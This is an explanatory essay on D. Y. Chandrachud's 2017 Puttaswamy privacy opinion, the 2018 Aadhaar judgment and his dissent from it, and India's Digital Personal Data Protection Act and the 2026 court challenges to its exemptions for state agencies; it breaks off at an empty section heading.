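# D. Y. Chandrachud's opinion in the Indian privacy case of 2017 and its use in data and AI governance

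## The 2017 case and what the opinion says about personal data

Dhananjaya Yeshwant Chandrachud is a retired Indian judge who joined the Supreme Court in May 2016 and was Chief Justice of India from November 2022 to November 2024, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *D.Y. Chandrachud*. Before joining the Supreme Court, he was chief justice of the Allahabad High Court, a judge in Bombay and a law officer of the central government. In August 2017 he wrote the lead opinion in *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India*, in which nine judges held unanimously that the Constitution protects a right to privacy. He based the right mainly on Article 21, which forbids the state to deprive anyone of life or personal liberty except by procedure established by law, and he treated people's control over data about themselves as part of the right. The ruling made privacy a fundamental right under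 Part III of the Constitution, so courts can test statutes and executive acts against it. Chandrachud also asked the government to create a legal regime for data protection, which India did not then have.

### From Aadhaar to a bench of nine

The dispute began with Aadhaar, a 12-digit identity number that the Indian government links to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge of the Karnataka High Court, challenged the scheme in 2012, before any statute governed it. He and the petitioners who joined him argued, among other things, that taking and storing biometrics on this scale violated privacy. Before a bench of three judges in 2015, the Attorney General accepted, according to Manupatra Academy's *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy and Ors. vs. Union of India (UOI) and Ors*, that the Supreme Court had recognised a right to privacy in a number of decisions.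 But he argued that Part III of the Constitution did not protect it, because larger benches had said so in *M. P. Sharma* (1954) and *Kharak Singh* (1962).

A bench of the Supreme Court cannot depart from the ruling of a larger one. The decisions in favour of privacy, such as *Gobind* (1975) on police surveillance and *PUCL* (1997) on telephone tapping, came from benches of three and two judges. Eight judges had decided *M. P. Sharma*, and six had decided *Kharak Singh*. If those two cases did deny a constitutional right to privacy, four decades of later case law rested on a mistake.

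In *M. P. Sharma*, investigators looking into alleged fraud in the Dalmia business group had seized documents under warrant. The petitioners objected that this forced them to give evidence against themselves, which Article 20(3) forbids. The judges disagreed. They also observed in passing that the Indian framers had not adopted a right to privacy comparable to the American Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures, and that judges had no justification for importing one into Article 20(3), which is a quite different guarantee.

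*Kharak Singh* concerned a man whom police in Uttar Pradesh had arrested over an armed robbery and released for lack of evidence. The police opened a file on him anyway, watched his house, tracked his movements and knocked on his door at night. A majority of the court struck down the night visits as an intrusion on personal liberty but upheld the rest of the surveillance, on the ground that the Constitution did not guarantee a right of privacy. Two judges, Subba Rao and Shah, would have struck down the whole regulation that authorized the surveillance.

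The three judges of 2015 referred the question to a larger bench. The case then went into what SCL's *India*, a note from a British association of technology lawyers, calls "cold storage", until the Chief Justice listed it in July 2017 with a few days' notice. Five judges sat first, saw that they could not overrule an earlier decision by eight judges, and called for a bench of nine. The nine judges heard argument for about two weeks and gave judgment on 24 August. They left a smaller bench to decide whether Aadhaar itself was lawful.

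The nine judges agreed on less than the length of the judgment might suggest. They wrote six opinions. According to the Supreme Court Observer's *Judgment of the Court in Plain English (I)*, Chandrachud wrote for himself, Chief Justice Khehar and Justices Agrawal and Nazeer, and the other five judges each wrote separately. Four judges are one short of a majority, so the lead opinion does not by itself bind later courts, even though it comes first and is the longest. All nine signed a short order overruling *M. P. Sharma* and *Kharak Singh* so far as those cases deny constitutional protection to privacy. They declared privacy an intrinsic part of life and personal liberty under Article 21 and a part of the freedoms that Part III guarantees, and they approved the later decisions that had said the same. A law journal's case note, *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy (Ret'd) and Anr v. Union of India and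 Ors*, describes a unanimous ruling by nine judges as rare, and more notable still because the court was reversing itself.

Chandrachud pointed out that the judges in *M. P. Sharma* had asked only whether privacy could be read into the rule against self-incrimination. They never considered Article 21, so their remark did not settle whether that article protects privacy. He also found the two halves of *Kharak Singh* inconsistent. The court had protected privacy in substance when it held that a midnight knock offends personal liberty because a home is a person's refuge, but it then denied that a right to privacy existed. The 1962 majority had also relied on *Gopalan* (1950), which treated each fundamental right as separate from the others. The court abandoned that approach in *Cooper* (1970) and *Maneka Gandhi* (1978), and has since read the rights together.

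### Why privacy counts as a constitutional right

Part III of the Constitution does not mention privacy, so Chandrachud had to derive the right. He starts from the claim that people have rights to life and liberty because they are human, and that the Constitution recognises these rights rather than creating them. This premise led him to overrule *ADM Jabalpur* (1976), in which a majority that included his father, Y. V. Chandrachud, held that people detained during the Emergency could not ask a judge to review their detention.

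He then turns to dignity, which the Preamble promises. The court had long read "life" in Article 21 as more than physical survival. On his account, a person has dignity because she can decide for herself how to live, what to believe and with whom to be intimate. She cannot do that if others make those decisions for her, or if she has no space to make them unobserved. He therefore concludes, "Dignity cannot exist without privacy." Because the court now reads the fundamental rights together, the argument also applies beyond Article 21. Freedom of religion, for example, includes the choice whether to tell anyone what one's religion is.

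He then distinguishes three things privacy gives a person: control over a physical space, autonomy in intimate decisions, and control over information about oneself. He bases everything he says about data on the third.

The government objected that the framers had discussed draft clauses on the secrecy of correspondence and on unreasonable searches, and had dropped them. Chandrachud answered that dropping two specific clauses is not the same as rejecting privacy as an element of liberty, and that the framers could hardly have fixed the meaning of liberty for a technology they had never seen. The first point is stronger. The second would justify very broad readings of liberty if taken alone, but he relies on it only after showing that the record of the debates is inconclusive.

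Counsel for the Union and several states also argued that privacy was an elitist concern, remote from people who need food and work, and that it had to give way to welfare programmes. Chandrachud replied that governments have often used the claim that the poor care only for economic well-being to excuse grave abuses, and that the poor depend more than anyone on being able to question officials about the benefits due to them. He cited the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that governments respond to hunger when citizens can put pressure on them, which is why functioning democracies have avoided major famines. Chandrachud added that privacy allows a person to resist a programme of forced sterilisation or compulsory drug trials, neither of which has historically threatened the rich.

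He dealt more briefly with the argument that privacy is merely a common law right, meaning one that judges have developed for suits between private parties. He held that it may be such a right, but the Constitution can still protect the same interest. He also rejected the argument that statutes already protected privacy adequately, because Parliament can repeal a statute by an ordinary majority. In a passage on the rights of gay people, he wrote that the purpose of a fundamental right is to insulate its exercise "from the disdain of majorities, whether legislative or popular". He added that statutes often exist to carry out a constitutional right. He cited the Right to Information Act 2005 (RTI Act), which lets citizens demand records from public authorities but at the time exempted personal information whose release would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy.

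### What the state must not do, and what it must do

Chandrachud's opinion holds that the right to privacy places both a negative and a positive duty on the state. Under the negative duty, the state must not intrude on a person's life and liberty unless it can satisfy a three-part test of legality, legitimate aim and proportionality. Under the positive duty, it must take the measures needed to protect people's privacy, including from private actors.

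The positive duty matters in the data passages because most fundamental rights in India are enforceable only against the state. A person whose phone company sells her call records cannot ordinarily go to the Supreme Court and plead Article 21 against the company. But if the state has a duty to protect her, it must provide a law that binds the company. Chandrachud takes this approach, saying that privacy is endangered by non-state actors as well as by the state and looking to legislation for the remedy. He does not hold that citizens may enforce the fundamental right directly against firms. Bobde, writing separately, distinguished the two kinds of claim more explicitly, saying that the same interest in privacy supports a common law claim against a private person and a constitutional claim against the state.

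It is less clear how far a court could go in enforcing the positive duty. Chandrachud did not try to compel Parliament to pass a protective law, which would go beyond the ordinary judicial work of striking down intrusive ones.

### Informational privacy

The opinion's section headed "Informational privacy" begins at paragraph 170, on page 833 of the official reports. It opens with a long list of everyday things people do online: banking, trading shares, booking tickets, buying books, listening to music. Each transaction and each site visited leaves an electronic trace, usually without the user's knowledge. Chandrachud argues that these traces, which look inconsequential individually, together disclose a personality. He lists what an observer could learn from them: food habits, language, health, hobbies, sexual preferences, friendships, ways of dress and political affiliation.

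This is the aggregation argument, and it requires a court to consider what pieces of data reveal in combination. An older approach to privacy is to judge each item by whether it is secret or intimate, and a taxi receipt, for example, is neither. If the harm lies in the combination, judging items one at a time will miss it, however revealing the whole collection has become. The argument also bears on an objection from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, which Chandrachud sets out elsewhere in the opinion, that every breach of privacy is really a breach of some other right, such as a right over one's body or property. It is hard to say which other right a company breaches when it combines a thousand trivial records that it obtained lawfully.

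His examples come from online advertising as it stood in 2017. Websites place cookies, small files that let a site recognise a returning browser and record its behaviour. Algorithms turn browsing histories into profiles of users. Software scans e-mails to work out the writer's interests and show matching advertisements. Flying business class reveals something about a person's job and spending power, and booking taxis to shopping malls reveals her tastes as a customer. A woman who buys pregnancy-related medicines online can expect advertisements for baby products.

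The opinion's examples are uneven. A shop assistant could guess that a woman buying pregnancy medicines is pregnant, but could not remember the purchase for years, link it to her taxi rides and e-mails, and pass the result on. Chandrachud discusses algorithms as the means by which firms sort people into profiles. He offers no theory of artificial intelligence and does not discuss what should happen when a machine's output is used to decide whether someone receives a loan or a ration. Lawyers who cite these paragraphs against such systems are therefore extending them.

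Chandrachud quotes the telecom regulator's figures for the end of 2016, when India had about 391 million internet subscribers, or roughly 30 for every hundred people. Following an article by the legal scholar Christina Moniodis, he then explains why information is difficult for the law to protect. Many people can use the same information at once without using it up, so the person it concerns loses nothing that she would notice. People can also access it without leaving a visible mark. Finally, information is "recombinant", meaning that the output of one analysis can be the input of the next.

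Chandrachud observes that data mining, the automated search for patterns in large collections of data, can recombine information to produce facts about a person that she did not know and so could not have disclosed. He concedes that this puts judges in an awkward position, since no court can foresee every use of information or every harm that may follow. He adds that people who wear fitness devices or use social networks generate large amounts of data about their lives without thinking that they have volunteered it.

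He also distinguishes data protection from privacy in the narrow sense. Some data, such as medical records, carry a reasonable expectation of privacy, but a data protection law may also cover data that do not, because such laws protect a person's identity and autonomy as well as her secrets. He thinks this is why European law centres on consent and requires recipients of data to disclose how they transfer and use it. He adds that data collectors should not discriminate on the basis of ethnic origin, political or religious belief, health, genetic status or sexual orientation.

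### Data mining in the service of the state

Chandrachud describes data mining as a danger, but he also approves of it for certain ends. He quotes Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, who had argued that anonymity and encryption help terrorists, and that the public gains in security what it gives up in privacy as long as intelligence officers use what they learn only to defend the nation. Chandrachud concludes from this only that the state has a legitimate interest in monitoring the web to guard against terrorism and cyberattacks.

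The passage on welfare matters more for India. Chandrachud reasons that a state with scarce resources has a vital interest in seeing that benefits reach the people who qualify for them. Mining data for that purpose is a valid ground for insisting that people supply authentic data, but the state must use the data for its legitimate purposes and not, without authority, for extraneous ones. The government defended Aadhaar in just these terms and could cite the passage's approval of collecting authentic data, while the petitioners could cite the limits on its use.

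He treats public health separately, relying on a distinction between privacy and anonymity. Privacy hides the information, while anonymity hides whose information it is. A hospital that hands over a named patient's file invades her privacy. A health ministry may legitimately study hospital records to trace an outbreak of dengue or malaria if it keeps the patients anonymous. Chandrachud does not address the problem that the recombination argument from a few pages earlier raises here, which is that an analyst who can join enough data sets may be able to identify the patients again.

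### The nine principles and the request to the government

Chandrachud looked to a report the government already had for the content of a future law. In October 2012, a Planning Commission expert group chaired by the retired judge A. P. Shah had proposed a framework for both public bodies and private firms. Chandrachud set out in full the framework's nine central principles for anyone who controls personal data.

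| Principle | What it asks of whoever controls the data |
|---|---|
| Notice | Tell people in clear language, before collecting, what you do with their data |
| Choice and consent | Offer a choice, and take consent only after giving notice |
| Collection limitation | Collect only what the stated purpose requires, by lawful and fair means |
| Purpose limitation | Keep to that purpose, notify people if it changes, and destroy the data after use |
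| Access and correction | Let people see what you hold on them and correct or delete what is inaccurate |
| Disclosure of information | Share with third parties only after notice and consent, or as the law requires |
| Security | Guard the data against loss, misuse and unauthorised access |
| Openness | Make your practices and policies available in plain language |
| Accountability | Answer for compliance, with training and audits, and support the privacy regulator |

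Most of these principles apply to the moment of collection or to an identifiable act of sharing. They work reasonably well for cookies and e-mail scanning but badly for inferred facts, because a firm cannot give useful notice of something it has not yet discovered, and a person cannot meaningfully consent to disclosing something she does not know about herself. Purpose limitation comes closest to addressing this problem, since it restricts what anyone may do with data after lawfully obtaining them. Chandrachud did not say whether the nine principles would answer the concerns he had raised a few pages earlier. He presented them as a non-binding proposal and left the design to others.

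On 31 July 2017, while the nine judges were still hearing argument, the government had appointed a new committee under B. N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, to study data protection and suggest a draft bill. Chandrachud noted this and recommended that the government examine and put in place "a robust regime for data protection" that would balance individual interests against the legitimate concerns of the state. His examples of those concerns were national security, the prevention and investigation of crime, the encouragement of innovation and the spread of knowledge, and the prevention of waste in welfare benefits. He called these matters of policy for the government to consider, and set no deadline.

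Four of the nine judges made the request. The order that all nine signed mentions neither data protection nor informational privacy. At least six judges nevertheless accepted that the right covers personal information: those four; Nariman, who named informational privacy as one of three aspects of the right; and Kaul, who wrote at length about companies that track and profile their users. None of them ordered the government to legislate.

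## The test for state intrusions and its first use in the Aadhaar case of 2018

All nine judges in the 2017 case accepted that the state may sometimes override a person's privacy. Chandrachud's lead opinion sets three conditions. A law must authorise the intrusion. The intrusion must meet a need, which he defines as a legitimate state aim. It must also be proportionate, which he says ensures "a rational nexus between the objects and the means adopted to achieve them".

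The first condition rules out intrusions that officials carry out without a law authorising them. This was a difficulty for Aadhaar, because the government had run the programme since 2009 but Parliament passed the Aadhaar Act only in 2016. The law must also be just, fair and reasonable. The court has long required this of the "procedure established by law" in Article 21, and Chandrachud applied the same standard to the law's content.

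The second condition is much easier to meet because most government programmes serve one of the broad state concerns that Chandrachud listed, such as national security or preventing waste in welfare.

The third condition is ambiguous. Suppose a pension office wants to stop relatives from collecting the pensions of people who have died. Scanning every pensioner's fingerprints each month has a rational connection with that aim, and so does a yearly visit from an official. If the Constitution requires only a rational connection, the office may choose either. Under a stricter test, it could not scan fingerprints if the visits would achieve the aim. Chandrachud used the word "proportionality", which in European law includes the stricter test, but his definition left that test out. In *An analysis of Puttaswamy* (2017), four lawyers and policy researchers (Bhandari, Kak and colleagues) concluded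 that he had stopped short of the European standard, which requires narrow tailoring and the least restrictive means.

A year later he read his own test more strictly in his dissent from the Supreme Court of India's Aadhaar ruling, *Justice K S Puttaswamy (Retd) versus Union of India*, of 26 September 2018. He wrote that the state must show that its means encroach on privacy "only to the minimum degree necessary". He presented this as an explanation of the 2017 test, although it is considerably stricter than requiring a rational nexus.

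### The standards of the other five judges

Kaul's separate opinion in *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) vs. Union of India* (2017) came closest to Chandrachud's but set four requirements: the law must sanction the action; the action must be necessary in a democratic society for a legitimate aim; the extent of the interference must be proportionate to the need for it; and there must be procedural guarantees against abuse.

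The fourth requirement suits profiling, the danger that worried Kaul most. He took his definition from the European Union's data protection regulation of 2016, which describes profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, in particular to analyse or predict matters such as her work, health, reliability or movements. He warned that states could use it to discriminate by religion, ethnicity or caste, but added that it can also serve the public interest and national security. He wrote that people lose control over their lives if others make important decisions without their awareness or participation. Someone who does not know that an agency has profiled her cannot complain about it, so a right to sue afterwards protects her poorly and the safeguards have to be in place beforehand.

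Kaul also wrote, at paragraph 77, that the right protects "the inner sphere of the individual" from interference by the state and others. Readers easily misattribute this line to Chandrachud, whose opinion people usually cite.

Chelameswar proposed a range of tests. In most cases he would ask only whether the intrusion was just, fair and reasonable under Article 21. For claims that deserve the strictest scrutiny, he would require a "compelling State interest", a standard from American law that also requires the legislature to frame the measure narrowly. He left later judges to decide case by case which claims those were.

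For Nariman and Bobde, the test depended on which freedom an intrusion affects. If police tap a journalist's telephone, they interfere with her speech as well as her personal liberty. The state must then justify the tap under Article 21 and also show that it falls under one of the grounds for limiting speech in Article 19(2). Nariman thought that a statute requiring people to hand over information could pass this test if it barred officials from passing the information on without a compelling public interest. Sapre, the ninth judge, referred to restrictions based on "social, moral and compelling public interest", a phrase that Bhandari and her colleagues found hard to tie to the constitutional text.

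Bhandari and her colleagues' main criticism is that the judges agreed privacy was not absolute but left it unclear how to assess a violation. Counting votes resolves only a little of this uncertainty. Chandrachud's opinion, which represented four judges, and Kaul's make five votes for proportionality, from which Bhandari and her colleagues infer that a majority had adopted the European standard. Their own reading of Chandrachud weakens that inference. If his version does not require a search for milder means, only Kaul clearly voted for the strict version, and they accept that Kaul's additions are not part of the majority view.

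They also supply the best reply, that later benches could settle the content of the test as cases arose. The nine judges had no programme before them to assess, and their standards overlap more than they appear to when listed. Nariman and Bobde, for instance, keep the test under Article 21 and add others to it. Every version requires at least a law with a just, fair and reasonable procedure. The reply is reasonable, but leaving the test unsettled meant that the judges in the Aadhaar case had to decide how strict it was while deciding whether the country's largest identity programme passed it.

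### How the majority tested Aadhaar

IndiaSpend reported that five judges heard the challenge over 38 days, on petitions from 27 organisations and individuals. Four upheld the scheme. Sikri (2018), in *Justice K.S.Puttaswamy(Retd) vs Union Of India*, wrote for himself, Chief Justice Dipak Misra and Justice Khanwilkar, and Justice Ashok Bhushan also voted to uphold it. The central provision, section 7 of the Aadhaar Act, lets the government require people to prove that they hold an Aadhaar number, or to authenticate themselves by fingerprint or iris, before they receive any subsidy, benefit or service paid for from the Consolidated Fund of India, the main public account. Ministries had applied section 7 to 252 schemes by the time of the judgment.

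Sikri began with the 2017 test. According to India Legal's *Aadhaar verdict*, he held that Article 21 covers only matters in which a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy. He then found that the Aadhaar Act met the requirement of a law, and that its purpose of getting social benefits to those who deserve them was a legitimate aim.

He divided proportionality into four stages, according to Bar and Bench's account of the judgment. First, the measure must have a legitimate goal, which repeats the second condition of 2017. Second, it must be a suitable means of furthering that goal, which is the same requirement as the rational nexus. Third, there must be no less restrictive but equally effective alternative, a requirement the lead opinion had left out. Fourth, the measure must not have a disproportionate impact on the person whose right it restricts.

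The majority held that Aadhaar passed all four parts of the test. The goal was to deliver welfare to the people entitled to it, and checking identity was a suitable way to do so. They found no less intrusive alternative that would work equally well. In the balancing, they considered the information that the scheme collects, at enrolment and at each authentication, to be minimal. They weighed that small intrusion against the right to life of poor people, which welfare payments protect, and a conception of dignity that, as The Quint reported, included the community's point of view as well as the individual's.

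Sikri acknowledged that authentication sometimes fails and said he was not trivialising the trouble this causes the elderly, the very young and the disabled. But he put the failure rate at 0.232 per cent, according to The Hindu's *Aadhaar gets thumbs up from Supreme Court*, and reasoned that dismantling the scheme would disturb the 99.76 per cent for whom it worked.

The majority nevertheless narrowed the scheme, mostly where it extended beyond welfare and taxes. Chandrachud reached the same result on several of these points.

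| Issue | Majority | Chandrachud |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the Act as a money bill | Valid | Invalid, so the whole Act falls |
| Aadhaar as a condition of welfare | Valid, but not for the schooling of children aged 6 to 14 | Disproportionate |
| Linking Aadhaar to the income tax number | Valid | Falls with the Act |
| Demands by banks and mobile companies | Barred | Disproportionate; mobile companies must delete the data they hold |
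| Use by private companies | Struck down | Unconstitutional |
| Disclosure for national security under section 33(2) | Struck down | Lacks rules to limit the data disclosed |

The majority also required a parent's consent to enrol a child, allowed children to leave the scheme when they reached adulthood, and stopped examination bodies from demanding candidates' Aadhaar numbers.

### Chandrachud's dissent

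Chandrachud accepted that the state has a legitimate aim in identifying people so that benefits reach those entitled to them. He rejected almost all the rest of the state's case, beginning with its defence of the way Parliament had passed the Act.

The government had introduced the Aadhaar Act as a money bill, a category that lets the lower house bypass the upper. Article 110 reserves that category for bills that deal "only" with listed financial matters, such as payments out of the Consolidated Fund. Chandrachud was willing to assume that section 7 qualified. But the Act also set up an authority, created criminal offences and permitted the use of Aadhaar numbers for "any purpose", and none of this was on the list. The government replied that these provisions were incidental to the delivery of subsidies. He answered that courts look for a law's main purpose when they decide which legislature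 may pass it, but cannot use that method to apply an article that says "only". On this view, the scheme has no valid legal basis and fails the first condition of the 2017 test. ThePrint's *The lazy person's guide to the Supreme Court's landmark Aadhaar judgment* reported that the majority saw nothing wrong with the money bill route.

He still considered the rest of the challenge. On profiling, he quoted a warning in a 2010 government paper that the number would link databases that had until then been separate. He gave the example of manual scavengers, who clear human waste by hand and often belong to particular castes. The Act keeps caste out of Aadhaar's central database. But when someone rescued from this work links her number to a rehabilitation scheme, the scheme's database records her former work, and anyone able to search by the number can find it. Chandrachud added that the authentication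 log could show where a person's transactions had taken place over the previous five years. If private companies also used the number, they could predict people's preferences and perhaps influence how they vote.

This reasoning applies the aggregation argument of 2017 to a government programme. The majority looked at how much Aadhaar collects about each person and reasonably found that it collects little, while Chandrachud looked at how much an official or a company could learn by using the number to join other records. He relied more on what the design made possible than on proof that anyone had already built profiles this way. The majority rejected the broader charge that Aadhaar creates a surveillance state.

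He had more evidence on exclusion. Biometric matching is probabilistic: a machine compares a fresh fingerprint with a stored record and accepts it if the two are close enough. Setting the threshold higher keeps out more impostors but also turns away more of the right people. Age, illness and manual labour all wear down fingerprints, so the errors fall most heavily on people who depend on welfare. A parliamentary committee had noted in 2011 that failures might reach 15 per cent because so many Indians work with their hands. The dissent also quotes estimates from the Union government's Economic Survey for 2016–17:

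| Place | Estimated authentication failure rate |
|---|---|
| Jharkhand | 49% |
| Rajasthan | 37% |
| Gujarat | 6% |
| Krishna District, Andhra Pradesh | 5% |

Chandrachud explained that such a system is hard to run in a ration shop because the customer's number must appear correctly on the ration list, and the shop's machine, the internet connection, the remote servers and the fingerprint software must all work at the same moment. He cited a survey of 80 households in Hyderabad, in which about 10 per cent had lost rations because part of this system failed, while 89 per cent had been receiving their full entitlement before the machines arrived. He also cited a study of 100 pensioners near Ranchi, 16 of whom were not receiving pensions because of problems with Aadhaar, and a report that 86,000 people with leprosy could lose their benefits under the scheme because the disease can destroy fingerprints.

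These studies are small, and some of the failures they describe, such as a number entered wrongly on a list, have nothing to do with biometrics. But the cause hardly matters to a family that gets no grain. Chandrachud held that no failure rate is acceptable in providing food.

His best-known sentence comes at the end of this discussion, at paragraph 269: "Dignity and rights of individuals cannot be based on algorithms or probabilities." He repeats it in his conclusions, with "made to depend on" in place of "based on". The immediate subject is fingerprint matching. In context, he objects to a system that withholds an entitlement because a match has failed, when the person has done nothing wrong and may have no other way to prove who she is. He cannot have meant that officials may never use a fallible method, since clerks who check paper documents also make mistakes.

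In his dissent, Chandrachud also discusses *Automating Inequality*, a book by the American political scientist Virginia Eubanks about computer systems in public services. Eubanks found that officials in Indiana refused a million applications for health care, food stamps and cash benefits in three years after an automated system began to treat any mistake on a form as a failure to cooperate. She also studied software that ranks homeless people for housing in Los Angeles and software that predicts child abuse in Pittsburgh. Chandrachud had written about algorithms in 2017 mainly as tools of advertisers, but in the dissent he wrote about governments that use them to decide who gets help. The dissent is therefore a better source than the 2017 lead opinion for lawyers who challenge automated decisions, although it carries less authority.

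### Why the results differed

The majority and Chandrachud both looked for a legitimate aim, a rational connection between the measure and that aim, and the absence of a less intrusive alternative. Chandrachud also looked for safeguards for stored data, such as consent, access and a chance to opt out. He would have reached a different answer from the majority even without considering these safeguards, because the two sides applied the requirement of necessity differently.

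One reason is the burden of proof. Chandrachud held that the state had to show it could not have secured food and other benefits without this intrusion, and that it had not done so. Sikri's third stage requires that no equally effective alternative exist, but his wording does not settle who must prove this. The burden can decide a case when the evidence is thin, as it was here, because nobody had run a national trial comparing Aadhaar with the alternatives. Chandrachud was also unpersuaded by the American cases the Attorney General cited, in which judges upheld laws requiring fingerprints from groups such as nuclear plant workers and stock exchange employees. He said those laws had narrow aims, whereas Aadhaar treated the whole population as potential fraudsters.

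The majority and Chandrachud also had different standards for what counts as an alternative. The majority counted a milder measure only if it was equally effective, while Chandrachud asked whether it would serve the state's purpose, which is an easier test to meet. He pointed out that pension offices already had rules for making sure they paid the right person, and he thought less intrusive checks would be enough for school meals and scholarships. In those passages he did not compare how much fraud each method would catch, so a judge who requires equal effectiveness could accept everything he says about pensions and still uphold the fingerprint scan.

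The evidence of exclusion includes two authentication failure rates that almost certainly measure different things. The rate of 0.232 per cent is for the whole system, while the rate of 49 per cent is an estimate for one state. The passage that Chandrachud quotes from the Economic Survey does not make clear whether it counts failed attempts or people who received nothing. Someone whose fingerprint scans on the third try has two failed attempts but still gets her rice. In December 2017 the government had also told departments to let people use other documents or a written register when authentication was impossible. Chandrachud replied that it should have planned for this before it deprived anyone of food. Ifri's *Questions of Fact* (2018), a paper from a French research institute, finds that the case raises important questions about the shortcomings of the court's practice of judicial review.

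Better figures would have narrowed the dispute but not ended it. Even the majority's failure rate, applied once to each of 1.2 billion people, gives about 2.8 million failures. Sikri weighed the people affected by such failures against the far larger number the scheme served and, as Bar and Bench reported, concluded that the benefits outweighed the problems of exclusion. Chandrachud argued that a court had to protect constitutional values even where only a small percentage of the population was affected. They disagreed about whether gains to many people can justify denying a few what the law already owes them. The four-stage test leaves judges to decide that for themselves at the balancing stage.

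The majority's version of the test is binding because three of the five judges signed Sikri's opinion. High Courts and smaller benches of the Supreme Court must therefore follow it, including its requirement that no equally effective and less restrictive measure be available. Chandrachud's dissent has only persuasive force. He would have barred all use of the Aadhaar data for a year and then had it destroyed unless Parliament passed a new law that met his objections. None of this took effect. In *Rojer Mathew* (2019), another bench of five doubted the majority's reasoning on money bills and referred that question to a larger bench. In January 2021 the court voted four to one against reviewing the Aadhaar judgment, with Chandrachud again dissenting.

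## India's data protection law and the disputes over it, 2017 to 2026

Parliament enacted the Digital Personal Data Protection Act (DPDP Act) in August 2023, six years after Chandrachud recommended a general data protection law. The Srikrishna committee produced a draft bill in 2018 that followed the 2017 ruling closely on surveillance. An agency could process personal data for the security of the state only under a law made by Parliament, and only as far as was necessary and proportionate. The government's own bill of December 2019 replaced those conditions with a power to exempt any agency by written order. A joint committee of Parliament proposed dozens of changes, and the government withdrew the bill in August 2022. It published a shorter draft that November and received over 22,600 comments on it, according to its Press Information Bureau (2025).

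The Act let the government choose when its provisions would take effect. The government set the dates only in November 2025, when it issued the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025). The rules setting up a Data Protection Board took effect immediately. The rules for consent managers, companies through which people can give and withdraw consent, take effect a year after publication. The main duties, including notice, security and erasure, begin eighteen months after publication, in mid-May 2027. Fox Mandal's *SC Hears Petitions Challenging DPDP Act Provisions Diluting the RTI* (2026), a law firm's summary from August 2026, gives the same eighteen-month period.

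Scroll's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* (2025) reported that the Act's amendment to the RTI Act took effect when the government notified the Rules. Officials can therefore withhold records under the privacy law for a year and a half before its main protections begin.

### How the Act compares with the nine principles

The DPDP Act binds both companies and public bodies, which addresses Chandrachud's concern about private actors. Its duties fall on the "data fiduciary", meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Most of the nine principles he set out in 2017 have a counterpart in the Act's official text (Ministry of Law and Justice, *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*, 2023), but each counterpart has limits.

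| Principle | Counterpart in the Act | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Section 5 | Applies only to requests for consent |
| Choice and consent | Section 6 | Section 7 lists nine uses that need no such request |
| Collection limitation | Section 6(1): consent covers only necessary data | For section 7 uses, the Rules add this limit only for state benefits |
| Purpose limitation | Sections 6(1) and 8(7): keep to the purpose, then erase | The erasure duty does not bind the state |
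| Access and correction | Sections 11 and 12 | Only against a data fiduciary to whom the person gave consent |
| Disclosure of information | Section 11(1)(b): people can learn who received their data | Not where an authority requested the data in writing to investigate an offence |
| Security | Section 8(5) | The government can exempt state agencies |
| Openness | Section 8(9): publish a contact for questions | No general duty to publish data practices |
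| Accountability | Sections 8(1) and 10 | Audits only for data fiduciaries that the government designates |

Under the law, consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be about as easy as giving it. If a telemedicine app asks for a patient's phone contacts and she agrees, her consent to share them is not valid, because the app does not need them to provide medical advice. In a dispute, the company has to prove that it gave notice and obtained consent.

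Section 7 matters more for dealings with the state. Under section 7(b), a public body that holds a person's data for one benefit may use them to decide whether she qualifies for another. The Act gives the example of a pregnant woman who enrols in a maternity programme, after which the government checks her data against other schemes. If the data come from a state database that the central government has notified for this purpose, she need not have given any consent. The Rules require the public body to inform her, use only the data it needs and make reasonable efforts to keep them accurate.

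Chandrachud's 2017 opinion gives some support to this arrangement, since he accepted data mining for welfare and objected only to unauthorized use of the data for unrelated purposes. Section 7(b) provides that authority, but it does little to address the concern about linked welfare databases that he raised in his Aadhaar dissent.

### The state exemptions

Section 17 goes further than section 7, because it removes duties even where the state has no consent and no benefit to deliver. Section 17(1)(c) covers data that anyone processes to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute an offence or a breach of any law. It removes most of the Act's duties and all the rights of the person concerned, but keeps the duty to secure the data. Section 17(2)(a) lets the central government exempt a state agency from the whole Act, on grounds such as national security, public order and friendly relations with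 foreign states. The exemption also covers the central government's use of any data the agency gives it.

Venkatesh Nayak, a right-to-information campaigner, challenged both provisions in the Supreme Court on 2 February 2026, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2026). His petition became the lead case. According to Fox Mandal's summary, he argues that the exemptions let officials and others collect and share data without review or objective scrutiny, and so lack the safeguards that proportionality requires. He relies partly on *Gujarat Mazdoor Sabha* (2020), a labour judgment written by Chandrachud, who treated safeguards against abuse as part of the proportionality test. Kaul's 2017 opinion listed such safeguards as one of its four conditions, but the lead opinion did not list them separately among its three.

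Section 17(2)(a) easily meets the requirement of a legitimate aim, since Chandrachud named national security as one. Necessity is harder to show. An intelligence agency cannot notify a suspect before watching him, but it could protect his data from hackers without compromising its work. Parliament kept that duty for criminal investigations in section 17(1)(c), so it could have given intelligence agencies a similarly narrow exemption. The government can also exempt an agency without giving reasons, setting a time limit or getting outside approval. The 2018 draft had expressly required necessity and proportionality.

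A court could still uphold the section and review each exemption as the government grants it. The Union had not yet filed its written defence when the case came up in August 2026. Solicitor General Tushar Mehta told the judges that the government would file its justification within two weeks and that this would remain "subject to judicial review", according to the Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to DPDP Act*. Judicial review is a partial answer to the critics, because an agency exempt from the DPDP Act remains bound by Article 21, and a person it spies on can ask a court to apply the three-part test to its conduct.

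She can do so only if she finds out. Section 36 lets the central government demand information from any data fiduciary, and rule 23 lets it forbid the company from telling the person concerned if disclosure might harm sovereignty or security. The Rules also make companies keep personal data, traffic data and logs for at least a year, for purposes such as national security and the performance of any legal function. In the official example, a customer of an e-book shop deletes her account after a purchase, but the shop must still keep her order details and the logs for the year. This requirement is hard to reconcile with purpose limitation, and it covers every customer, including those not suspected of anything.

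### The Board and the missing compensation

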